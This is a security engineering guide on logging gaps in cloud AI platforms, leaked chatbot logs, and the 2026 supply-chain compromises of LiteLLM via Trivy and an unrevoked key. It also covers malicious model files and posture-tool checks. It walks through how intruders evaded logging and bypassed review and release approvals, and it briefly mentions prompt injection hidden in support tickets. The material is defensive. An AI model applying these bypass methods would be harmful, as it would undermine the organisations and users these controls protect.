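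Google's Agent Platform, the successor to Vertex AI, always records changes to settings. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* says access records are off until the customer enables them, except for the BigQuery database service. Reading stored chat sessions counts as access, so an intruder who used a service agent's permission to read every session would leave no record by default. Adding passages to a search index also counts as access, and so, surprisingly, does deleting the index.

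Even with all of Google's logging turned on, no single log records both a prompt and who sent it. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* shows that the access record names the caller but omits the prompt, while the prompt log has the text but not the caller's identity or internet address. An investigator would probably have to match the two by time and model, which is easy for an isolated request but close to guesswork for hundreds in the same minute. If several programs share an ordinary API key, the access record shows the same service account for all of them. Keys for Google's "express mode" produce no access record that the customer can see.

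Google also lets customers save money by logging only a sample of prompts, and Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* uses 10% as an example. If a thief made 20 requests, a 10% sample would contain two on average, and there is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that it would contain none. Google doesn't record any request and answer that together exceed 10 MB, so a request with a large file pasted in could be missing from the log.

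On Azure, Microsoft automatically keeps an activity log of events such as creating a resource. More detailed logs are lost unless the customer creates a "diagnostic setting" to save them, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. For Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running models, the customer has to do this for each resource. The logs that must be saved this way include Foundry's own audit record of deployments and access-control events, so the activity log alone only partly covers changes to settings.

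Foundry's "RequestResponse" log category has a misleading name. Microsoft says it covers every request, with status codes and response times. But the default logging leaves out the inputs and outputs, according to *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, documentation from Elastic, which sells log-search software. To record them, the customer has to send requests through Microsoft's API Management gateway and turn on message logging.

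### What an investigator could reconstruct

Suppose someone steals the assistant's credential on a Friday. Over the weekend they search the letters through the cloud company's own document-search service and ask a model to summarise what they find.

With Amazon's defaults, the investigator would see model calls from an unfamiliar address, but no searches and no text. Google's defaults would record neither the searches nor the model calls. Microsoft automatically keeps totals of requests and tokens, so the investigator would see a jump in use without knowing who caused it. In all three cases the insurer couldn't tell which letters the thief had read. It might have to notify everyone whose letter was in the store, even if the thief had looked at only 50.

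Access records can also be misread. When Bedrock sends an answer piece by piece, AWS writes one entry for the call and another when the answer finishes, so counting both would double the apparent number of calls.

The insurer runs its own vector database, gateway and tool server, so the cloud company's logs won't show what happens inside them. The engineer has to turn on logging in each program. The gateway is the best place to record prompts because requests to both model providers pass through it. To catch a stolen provider key in use elsewhere, the engineer can compare the gateway's daily count of requests with each provider's usage figures. If the gateway sent 10,000 requests and the provider billed for 14,000, the other 4,000 came from somebody else.

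### When the log is what leaks

In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone could query over the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, the oldest from January 6, including users' chats and API keys in plain text. Fortune (2025) reported that the search took minutes. Wiz first checked about 30 public addresses, which mostly led to harmless pages, and then found the database on two unusual ports (numbered entry points on a machine). An outside test limited to the normal web ports would have missed it.

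Visitors had full control over the database, so an intruder could presumably have deleted entries, including any that showed the intrusion. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz kept its queries to a minimum, so its account doesn't establish how many users' chats were in the log or whether anyone else had read them.

The Sears databases without passwords were also logs. Fowler (2026), in *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, counted 3.7 million files from 2024 to 2026, with customers' names, addresses and appointment details. About 2.1 million were chat transcripts and 1.4 million were audio recordings with their transcripts. Fowler's total includes the recordings, although Wharton lists them as additional to the 3.7 million. Some customers failed to hang up, and the system kept recording their homes for up to four hours.

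Sears Home Services' parent company restricted access the day after Fowler's report. Fowler could not establish whether Sears or a contractor ran the databases, or how long they had been open. A password would have prevented the exposure, and even without one, deleting old records would have made it much smaller. If the files arrived evenly over two years, deleting them after 30 days would have left about 4%, or roughly 150,000. Fowler's *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* similarly advises companies to collect less data and limit how long they keep it.

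A login doesn't protect logs if anyone can use it. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, citing WIRED, describes a web console for Bondu's AI-enabled stuffed animals. The console had authentication but no useful authorisation, so anyone with a Gmail account could sign in and read children's conversations with the toys.

### How LiteLLM's logs collected keys

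A log can also collect credentials that nobody meant to record. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated March 18, describes how this happened through guardrails, which are checks that screen prompts or answers:

1. A program sent the gateway a request with its key in the authorisation header, the part of a web request that proves who is calling.
2. LiteLLM kept the header in its internal data while it handled the request.
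3. A guardrail that the customer had written returned all of that internal data, when a simple pass or fail would have been enough.
4. LiteLLM logged the guardrail's output without removing the header.

The key could then appear in readable form in LiteLLM's spending logs and in traces, which follow one request through several programs. Administrators could see the spending logs, and anyone with access to the company's tracing system could see the traces. The fault didn't let outsiders bypass a login, and it only affected customers whose guardrails returned too much data. But many companies let all their developers read traces, so dozens of people could have seen a key that only one program should have held.

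LiteLLM fixed the fault in version 1.82.3. Upgrading doesn't remove keys from old logs, so LiteLLM also told affected customers to check the logs they had kept and replace any key that might be in them.

LiteLLM had similar flaws before. Aikido (2024) reported in June that spending logs could include the raw request with its authorisation header. Some later versions masked keys in the logs, but according to Intruder they hid only the first five characters, leaving almost the whole key readable.

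Braintrust, an AI evaluation company, found that its tool for tracing LiteLLM requests could record provider credentials. It fixed this by recording only fields on a list known to be safe. This is better than removing fields known to be dangerous, because a developer can add a dangerous field that isn't yet on the removal list.

### Setting up the insurer's logs

The engineer should first decide what each record is for, because that determines what it must contain. To find out who read a letter, an investigator needs an identity, a time and a document number, but not the letter's text. The text may be essential, though, for working out why the assistant gave a customer a false phone number.

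Suppose customers send the assistant 10,000 questions a day. Each question, with the conversation so far and the answer, takes up 5 KB, and the five passages sent with it take up another 10 KB. A complete prompt log would grow by 150 MB a day and reach 4.5 GB after 30 days. Storing it would cost almost nothing, so nobody would log less to save money. But the log would contain 1.5 million passages, an average of more than 37 for each of the 40,000 letters, and would duplicate much of the bucket.

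Instead, the insurer can log each passage's number and a fingerprint, which is a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text changes. This cuts the log to about 50 MB a day. If an attacker altered a passage, the fingerprint would reveal the change but not the false text, so the insurer would also need backups of the vector database.

| Record | Daily volume | Kept for | Total | Who can read it |
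|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting changes | About 50 entries | 400 days | 20,000 entries | Security team |
| Access records, five per question | 50,000 entries, 50 MB | 400 days | 20 GB | Security team |
| Prompts and answers, without passages or credentials | 10,000 entries, 50 MB | 30 days | 1.5 GB | Two named investigators |

Programs should remove credentials before they write a log entry, because copies of the entry spread quickly. The code that removes the credentials also needs testing. In September 2026, one LiteLLM customer had repeated outages after LiteLLM began masking credentials in its record of failed attempts. While a provider kept failing and a database was unreachable, the record roughly doubled in size with each retry. LiteLLM says one process used 61 GB of memory.

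The people who run the logging system don't need to read what customers wrote. On Amazon's storage, the insurer can encrypt the logs with a customer-managed key that these operators aren't allowed to use. Google has a separate role for reading access records, but that role restricts access only while the records are in their default location. If somebody copies them to another storage area, anyone who can read logs there can read them.

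Each access record should carry a random session number, and the list matching numbers to customers should be stored elsewhere. Without session numbers, every customer's requests will appear under the assistant's single identity. Bedrock accepts such a label with each request, but the calling program supplies it, so someone who stole the credential could omit or invent it.

The insurer also has to prevent an intruder from deleting the logs. It can send them to a separate cloud account and use storage that blocks deletion until a set date. Bedrock can only send its prompt log to a bucket in the same account and region, so the insurer would have to copy that log to the separate account promptly. Turning off logging is itself a setting change and should trigger an alert.

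Storage that prevents deletion can conflict with a customer's request to erase their data. Prompts are kept for only 30 days, so any conflict over them is short. For access records, the insurer can delete the link between the customer and the session number.

Some copies will be outside the insurer's control. Google Cloud can share prompts and answers for certain Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, with Anthropic in real time so that Anthropic's safety staff can look for abuse, but only if the customer consents. The insurer's 30-day limit wouldn't apply to those copies. The engineer can check whether sharing is on by requesting the model's configuration.

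### Testing with a fake secret

Planted credentials can reveal who reads prompts at outside providers, and a similar test works on the insurer's own logs:

1. Create a gateway key with a spending limit of a few cents. It has to work, because a key that the gateway rejects would test only the handling of errors.
2. Use it to send a question containing an odd phrase, such as "violet heron 4417", and a made-up password.
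3. Put a second made-up password in a test customer's ticket, and ask the assistant about that ticket so the tool server returns it.
4. Send one request that each guardrail blocks and one that fails at the provider.
5. Wait for the logs to arrive, which Microsoft says can take 15 minutes on Azure. Then search every log, trace, error report and backup for the key, the phrase and both passwords.
6. Cancel the key.

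The phrase should appear only in the prompt log. If it is missing there, the log isn't recording that route. If it appears somewhere else, such as a developer's error-reporting tool, the inventory is missing a place where customer data is stored. The key and the passwords should not appear anywhere.

The engineer should search for the last few characters of each secret as well as the whole secret. Some LiteLLM versions masked only the first five characters of a key, so a search for the whole key would have found nothing. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade and whenever someone adds a guardrail.

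Testing the permissions takes a few more minutes. An ordinary developer's account should not be able to open the prompt log, and an operator's account should not be able to delete yesterday's records.

Datadog's automated rule *Bedrock model invocation logging should be enabled* checks that prompt logging is on and that any bucket receiving the logs is not public. As written, the rule would not flag a text chatbot that logged only images, or a log that every employee could read.

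### Full prompts, data minimisation and the EU AI Act

Investigators have good reasons to want full prompts. If a customer hides an instruction to the model in a support ticket, the exact wording of that instruction may be the only evidence of the attack, and a summary would probably omit it. According to Prowler, an open-source security posture tool, prompt injection and misuse of credentials may go unnoticed without prompt logs.

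By contrast, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and bars organisations from keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. It also gives extra protection to health data, such as the diagnoses in the letters. A possible future need is a weak purpose for keeping two years of diagnoses.

The insurer's table is one compromise. If somebody discovers a theft after three months, the access records will still show which sessions and letters it involved, but the prompts will be gone. The insurer can reduce that loss by suspending deletion for the affected sessions as soon as it receives an alert. The remaining loss seems acceptable, since most investigations of stolen data depend more on who read what than on how the prompts were worded.

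Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. The article doesn't require logging full prompts. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match.

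Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its behaviour and, where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe a log format, but it is hard to see how an organisation could detect such attacks without a record of its document searches.

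Articles 19 and 26 require both the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The insurer's 400-day access records would meet that minimum, but its 30-day prompt log might not if a regulator decided that prompts were part of the system's automatic logs.

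The support assistant is probably not high-risk, because it only answers questions about claims. But the Act lists systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, so this would change if the insurer used the assistant's output to set health premiums.

The duties for high-risk systems in listed uses like this one start on December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. Both dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, so compliance guides that give August 2026 are out of date.

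## Checking libraries and release pipelines

A Python package could steal the insurer's keys even if the insurer had blocked public access to its servers, reduced every role's permissions and removed sensitive data from its logs. A library runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so the engineer also has to check how third-party code gets into the assistant and who could change it before it gets there.

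### How a library reaches the assistant

Suppose the insurer's gateway runs LiteLLM. A new version gets from LiteLLM's developers to the insurer's servers in roughly five steps:

1. The developers add a change to their source code on GitHub.
2. Their release pipeline builds a package from the source and uploads it to PyPI. It also builds a container image, which is a copy of the program bundled with everything it needs to run.
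3. The insurer's build pipeline reads a list of the libraries it needs and downloads them, along with any libraries that those libraries need.
4. The pipeline tests the result and packs it into the insurer's own image.
5. The cloud company starts the image, and LiteLLM's code runs under the gateway's service identity.

An attacker who controls any of the first four steps can add code that runs in the fifth. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, warns that the package on PyPI may not match the source on GitHub. An engineer who reviews the source may therefore be reading code that the assistant doesn't run.

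The surest way to avoid a compromised library is not to install it. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's API and never installs that package.

### Exact versions and hashes

If the insurer's list gives only the name "litellm", every build installs the newest version. Pinning the entry to version 1.106.2 makes every build install that version until somebody edits the list. Pinning has to cover indirect dependencies too, because a company that never chose LiteLLM may still install it through a framework such as MLflow or CrewAI.

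On some services, a version number is a label that the publisher can move to different content. In March 2026 attackers took control of Trivy, an open-source security scanner. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), they moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub build step to malicious code. Any pipeline that specified one of those versions by its label got the malicious code.

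A lock file lists every package with its version and a hash, which is a fingerprint of the package file's contents. The installer refuses any file whose hash doesn't match the one listed. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the popular command "pip freeze" doesn't create a real lock file, because it records only names and versions.

To test whether the pipeline checks hashes, the engineer can change one character of a hash in a copy of the lock file and run the build, which should fail.

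A pinned library doesn't receive security fixes until somebody updates it, so many teams let a tool propose updates. PyPI recommends combining this with a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in, for example, the past three days. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions published in March and October within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have skipped them all.

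Cooldowns work only if somebody examines new packages in the meantime. They also delay urgent fixes, so the update tools Dependabot and Renovate ignore cooldowns for security updates by default. A cooldown in the Python installer doesn't cover software installed by other means. For example, it would not have affected Trivy, which LiteLLM's pipeline installed through the operating system's package manager.

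### What a build can read and who can release

A build pipeline needs powerful credentials to release software, but most of its jobs don't release anything. The insurer's pipeline might have five credentials and four jobs.

| Job | Runs outsiders' code | Could read | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | All five credentials | None |
| Security scan | Yes | All five credentials | None |
| Integration tests | Yes | All five credentials | A test key for one model provider, with a spending limit |
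| Release | Pinned tools only | All five credentials | A short-lived token that can publish the assistant |

The engineer can check the third column by adding a temporary step to each job that prints the names, but not the values, of the secrets available to it. This check is worth running on a new branch (a separate line of changes to the code) as well as the main one, because if a job on any branch can read the release credential, anyone who can create a branch can steal it.

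Some triggers for GitHub workflows, which are automated series of jobs, are also dangerous. When a stranger proposes a change, the "pull_request_target" trigger can start a workflow that has access to the project's secrets. PyPI advises avoiding this trigger because it is difficult to use securely. The free tool zizmor finds many such settings.

The next step is to check who can publish. PyPI used to rely on long-lived tokens. With its newer option, Trusted Publishing, a project names the pipeline that may upload its packages, and PyPI gives that pipeline a short-lived token for each release. The insurer can set up its own image registry in a similar way, but it then has to cancel the old tokens, because a stolen one would still work.

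A release should also need approval from someone other than the person who started it. The engineer can test this by starting a harmless release and trying to approve it from the same account. The engineer should list everyone who can change the approval rule, since any of them can change it and then release without a second person's approval.

### Model files that run code

The model that the data scientist's notebook downloads for fine-tuning can be as dangerous as a library. Many Python programs save models in the pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the program's objects. Those instructions can call functions, including ones that run system commands, and the program executes them as it loads the file. A malicious file can therefore steal the notebook's credentials before anyone uses the model.

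A study by Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), also titled *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, found 85 instances of unsafe file loading in developers' posts. The main remedy developers recommended was safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without executable code. Another proposal would have made Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, refuse pickle files unless the user set an environment variable allowing them.

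PyTorch, which many of these programs use, has a "weights only" mode that restricts what a pickle file can do. This mode has been the default since version 2.6, but older code may turn it off, so the engineer should search for that. Transformers has a "trust_remote_code" setting, which allows Python code from a model's page to run alongside the model. The safetensors format doesn't protect against this code because it is in a separate file. The insurer should leave this setting off unless somebody has reviewed the code and pinned that exact revision.

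Models need to be pinned to a specific version for the same reason libraries do. A notebook that requests a model by name alone may get different files next month. One developer in Nguyen, Le and Babar's sample called the automatic download in Transformers a "security hole".

Scanners for malicious model files exist, but developers in the study reported that the scanners sometimes flagged harmless files. A tester can check the notebook directly by making a pickle file that only writes a line to a text file when a program opens it. The notebook should refuse to load the pickle file. If the insurer needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, somebody can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine with no credentials.

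### What developers report

Nguyen, Le and Babar collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. Using a classifier and some manual checking, they identified 312,868 as related to security, and they analysed 753 of those by hand. They sorted the contents into 32 types of issue and 24 types of solution.

| Group of issues | Share of the 753 posts |
|---|---|
| Software that doesn't work together | 34.5% |
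| Insecure dependencies | 24.0% |
| Ways to run unauthorised code | 22.6% |
| Deployment and infrastructure | 21.7% |
| Model outputs | 10.8% |
| Prompts and other model inputs | 7.6% |
| Exposed data | 6.0% |

A post can appear in several rows. The most common problems in deployment and infrastructure were insecure defaults and users' misconfigurations. Developers had far more solutions for ordinary software than for models and data. The researchers counted 369 for systems and software and six for data.

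The study is good evidence that developers of AI projects mostly discuss familiar software problems, but weaker evidence about which problems do the most damage. The largest group is crashes and incompatible versions, which many security engineers wouldn't count as security issues. Crashes are also easy to notice, while a build token with too many permissions causes no trouble until somebody steals it. One post reported such a token in the Keras Tuner project and warned that an attacker could use it to release malicious packages.

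About 13% of the posts that the classifier selected for the sample were not about security. If that holds for the whole collection, roughly 40,000 of its 312,868 posts aren't about security. Only 320 posts in the collection were linked to a CVE number, so an engineer who follows only CVE announcements would miss nearly everything developers discuss.

### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

The first of LiteLLM's two compromises began in the pipeline of another company, Aqua Security. In late February, according to SOCRadar, somebody exploited the "pull_request_target" trigger in the GitHub workflows for Aqua's tool Trivy and stole a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, and the intruder kept some access. On March 19 a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to release a malicious version of Trivy.

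LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a security scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three settings that allowed this to lead to a compromise of LiteLLM itself. The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning a version, all jobs shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read the credentials, and attackers used them to publish releases.

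Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on March 24. The code hidden in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for an unrelated program. Both versions searched the machine for cloud keys, passwords and other credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the official Docker image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned.

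LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI runs the registry, so its figure is probably right, and anyone who installed LiteLLM an hour after the upload may have been affected. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of these versions. It estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time were unpinned and fetched the newest version.

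In August, SOCRadar reported that stolen build files came from more than 2,500 organisations. The headline of Ofonagoro (2026), *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, attributes that total to LiteLLM, but Trivy probably accounts for most of it. SOCRadar had dated records for 2,188 organisations, and the records for 2,085 of them (95%) show theft before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed.

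SOCRadar, which sells threat intelligence, describes these organisations as potentially exposed, not as confirmed victims. The files also came from build pipelines, so they may not cover laptops and servers where people installed LiteLLM. Nobody has a good count of the organisations that the LiteLLM packages harmed.

LiteLLM released a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline on March 30. The new pipeline ran security scans and tests in isolated environments and kept releases in a separate repository. It used Trusted Publishing for PyPI and signed every Docker image. These changes addressed the causes of the March compromise, but they didn't protect against someone who controlled the GitHub account that the whole pipeline depended on.

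### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

On October 21, that pipeline published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. LiteLLM's first explanation was partly wrong. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), which summarizes that explanation in Korean, reports that the company first believed the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an exposed LiteLLM installation. Jensen and Wang (2026) give the company's corrected account, dated October 23, in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

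The chain started on May 27, when somebody at LiteLLM saved a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that lets AI agents propose code changes. The company quickly noticed and overwrote the file. It also identified the exposed keys that needed revoking, but it never revoked the master key, which remained active. LiteLLM could have caught this by sending the platform a request with the old key and checking that it was refused.

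On October 10, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to get into the platform. A firewall that admitted only LiteLLM's own network would probably have stopped an outsider from using the key. The outside test would have shown whether the platform had such a firewall, if the company's inventory still included an experimental project from months earlier.

Inside the platform, the attacker found an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker owner-level access to every repository. The platform needed a token to propose code changes, but a service identity limited to a few repositories would have been enough. GitHub issues this type of token after a two-factor login, so the attacker could make sensitive changes without another login check. An engineer could have detected the problem by querying GitHub for the token's account, then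 using the token to open a repository that the agents had no reason to read.

The attacker then created branches in internal repositories and added workflows that copied out the build secrets. These included credentials for other internal systems and similar GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers. The misconfigurations were allowing workflows on new branches to read secrets and including people's personal tokens among those secrets. Printing the names of available secrets from a test branch would have shown both.

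*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that secret-stealing workflows ran 11 days before the malicious LiteLLM release. An alert for unfamiliar workflows might have given LiteLLM more than a week to respond.

Next the attacker tried to change LiteLLM's release repository so that it would fetch its code from a malicious repository. Strict rules about who could approve a change blocked this at first, even though the attacker had several stolen identities. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the rules and push the change directly.

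The setting that failed let an owner override the rules alone. An engineer could find this by copying the rules to a test repository and trying to push an unapproved change as an owner. GitHub owners can usually change such rules, so the company also needs to keep the number of owners small and alert a second person whenever a rule changes.

The last safeguard was release approval. Normally, an authorised engineer started a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approved it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Comparing the live rule with the written policy would have revealed the exception, and an automatic expiry date would have limited how long it lasted.

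The owner's token could override the code review and, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge, could have relaxed the release rule too. The controls therefore weren't really independent, although LiteLLM initially wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang think the attacker used separate identities to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log. Keeping the physical device in the process might therefore not have stopped the release, but it would have forced the attacker to make another change that somebody could notice.

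The malicious package appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the package became unavailable at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. A practice withdrawal outside office hours would have revealed this delay.

### Why the signature was valid

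LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. The attacker had changed what the pipeline built, and the pipeline signed the result as usual. Like the signature on a bill of materials, this one proved which key had signed the file and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the code was safe or that LiteLLM's developers had written it.

Signatures would have been more useful in March. LiteLLM believes those attackers bypassed its pipeline and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. If LiteLLM had already been signing its packages in the pipeline, a user who checked for a signature would have noticed it was missing.

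LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and moved to "keyless" signing on November 15. The pipeline now gets a short-lived certificate for each release, so there is no stored key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the instructions for checking a December release, which tell users to confirm that the certificate names the workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. This check probably wouldn't have helped in October either, because the attacker ran a release from that repository.

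Users could have used a provenance record, which lists the source code a pipeline used, to see that the code came from an unfamiliar repository, if the record covered that repository and they compared it with the one they expected. LiteLLM had planned to add provenance records after the March compromise.

### Who installed the October version

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, or roughly 480 a minute. PyPI put LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute in March, so if the rate was the same in October, about 28% of installations fetched the malicious version. More users may have been pinning versions by then, but the estimate is rough because LiteLLM's total installations could have changed in seven months. Many build pipelines probably downloaded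 the package repeatedly, in which case far fewer than 49,000 organisations were affected.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware used Python's startup files, as the second March version had. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run, the first step in LLMjacking. By October 26 no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

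This time the official Docker images were malicious too. Anyone who ran the image labelled "latest" between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC could have received the malware, so companies that had switched to official images because of the March compromise were not protected. Companies that had pinned an earlier version by hash were safe in both cases, as long as they didn't update during those hours.

The insurer can't tell from the version it runs now whether it was affected. One build could have installed 1.107.0 at noon and another could have replaced it an hour later, by which time the malware would have had every credential on the build machine. The engineer has to search the build records for 1.107.0, including records of test builds the insurer never released. If every build uses a lock file, the engineer can find the answer in the lock file's edit history in a few minutes.

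## How posture tools detect misconfigurations

A posture tool can repeat many of the engineer's checks every day. It starts with an inventory, which most tools build automatically, and ends with a ranked list of problems.

### Reading the settings

The tool needs its own identity to inspect the insurer's cloud account. For Amazon's cloud, Prowler requires two ready-made sets of permissions, SecurityAudit and ViewOnlyAccess, plus a few more read-only permissions for certain checks. With these it can list every bucket and show who may open it, but can't change anything. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS security model and authentication* describes a commercial tool that similarly uses read-only access wherever possible and needs further permissions only for functions the customer adds. The insurer should guard this identity closely, because anyone who stole its credential could draw up the same list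 of weaknesses.

Each cloud company describes permissions in its own way, so the tool converts them to a common format. The format in Palo Alto Networks' *How does Effective Permission Calculation work?* has five parts. One permission of the insurer's notebook might look like this:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The identity that may act | The notebook's role |
| Action | What it may do | Read files |
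| Destination | What it may act on | All 31 buckets |
| Policy | The document containing the permission | The default storage policy |
| Granter | What connects the identity to the policy | The role itself |

If the role had inherited this permission, the granter would be the data science group, and the engineer would know to remove it there.

A tool can test only the settings it has read. In November 2025, AWS added 49 resource types, including some from Bedrock and SageMaker, to AWS Config, its service for recording settings (AWS, 2025). Rules that rely on AWS Config couldn't test those types before then. A customer that records only selected types has to add the new ones itself.

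### Testing one setting at a time

Even a simple rule, such as one for public buckets, can require checking several settings. On Amazon, either a bucket's policy or its access list can make it public, and a separate setting, Block Public Access, can override both. The rule below follows the logic of AWS's *s3-bucket-public-read-prohibited*, but checks only buckets that feed a model.

```
for each bucket:
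    if the bucket feeds no model, notebook or vector database:
        go to the next bucket
    open_by_policy = the policy lets anyone read
                     AND nothing blocks public policies
    open_by_list   = the access list lets anyone read
                     AND nothing blocks public access lists
    if open_by_policy OR open_by_list:
        report "public bucket feeds a model"
```

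An ordinary cloud rule would report a bucket of press photographs as well as the letters. The first test excludes the photographs, but it depends on the data lineage in the inventory. If the inventory has missed a connection, a rule with this test will silently skip a public bucket, so the insurer should run the ordinary rule too.

Prowler and AWS both publish rules on access, encryption and logging. Each row below describes the fault that makes the rule fail.

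| Subject | Prowler | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Everyone, or anyone with an Amazon account, can open a bucket | The public can read a bucket |
| Encryption | A SageMaker notebook has no customer-managed key | The same |
| Logging | Bedrock does not record prompts and answers | A bucket does not record requests for its files |

Prowler's *S3 bucket is not publicly accessible to Everyone or Authenticated Users* and AWS both rate a public bucket as critical. Prowler's *SageMaker notebook instance is encrypted with a KMS key* and AWS's *sagemaker-notebook-instance-storage-vol-kms-encrypted* both check the field that holds the key's identifier. A notebook that relies on the provider's default encryption therefore fails both rules, even though its disk is encrypted. Prowler rates this failure as high severity.

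The insurer would need both logging rules because they cover different records. Prowler's rule would detect that nobody is recording what people ask the assistant, and the AWS rule, listed in AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon S3*, would detect that nobody is recording who reads the letters. A third rule, from the security company Trend Micro, checks that the prompt log goes to a non-public bucket in the customer's own account. Without it, a log redirected to another company's bucket would still count as switched on.

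A rule's title can be misleading. The first rule in AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for SageMaker AI* is that notebooks "should not have direct internet access", and AWS rates its severity high. But the setting mainly concerns the notebook's own connection to the internet, which it needs to train models, and AWS wants that traffic to pass through the customer's private network. Failing the rule doesn't mean that a stranger can open the notebook. Three of the first 12 rules on the list don't concern intruders, since two require labels and one requires a spare machine.

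### Classifying data and calculating permissions

To identify the buckets that matter most, the tool has to know which ones hold sensitive data. Amazon's Macie service scans the contents of buckets for such data. AWS's posture service, Security Hub, applies its "sensitive data" label only to buckets, according to AWS's *Supported trait types in Security Hub*. The insurer's vector database would not get the label, even though it contains passages from the same letters. Prowler's search for exposed machines with access to sensitive buckets relies on tags that the customer attaches, so it won't find the letters' bucket if nobody has tagged it.

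Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* describes a built-in classifier that also covers newer storage types, such as Amazon's S3 Vectors for embeddings. Unlike a settings check, a classifier has to open the files, so the insurer should give it a separate identity.

The tool also has to calculate effective permissions, meaning what an identity can do once every policy has had its effect. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains how Amazon combines policies within one account. Suppose the insurer has a monthly reporting job:

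1. The job's own policy lets it read 20 buckets.
2. Three other buckets have policies of their own that let the job in. Amazon adds these permissions together, which makes 23.
3. A company-wide policy allows storage only in European data centres, which hold 19 of the 23. The job needs permission from both levels, so 19 remain.
4. One of the 19 holds payroll files, and its policy explicitly denies the job access. An explicit denial overrides any permission, so the job can read 18.

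An engineer who read only the job's own policy would count 20 buckets and might miss the three that the buckets' policies allow the job to read. The tool repeats the calculation for every identity and follows the links between them.

Tools differ in which policies they include. AWS counts both company-wide service control policies, which restrict identities, and company-wide resource control policies, which restrict access to resources. Of these two, Palo Alto Networks lists only service control policies. It also counts policies attached to a resource for seven Amazon services, including storage and encryption keys but not Bedrock or SageMaker. According to AWS, Security Hub's single-setting rules don't account for company-wide policies, so they can flag a bucket that such a policy already protects.

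### Joining the results in a graph

A rule for a combination of settings has to follow connections from one component to the next. This one looks for a public notebook whose role can read sensitive data:

```
for each notebook:
    if the internet cannot reach it OR it requires a login:
        go to the next notebook
    for each store that the notebook's role can read:
        if the store holds sensitive data:
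            report the path internet -> notebook -> role -> store
```

"Can read" here refers to the effective permissions from the previous step.

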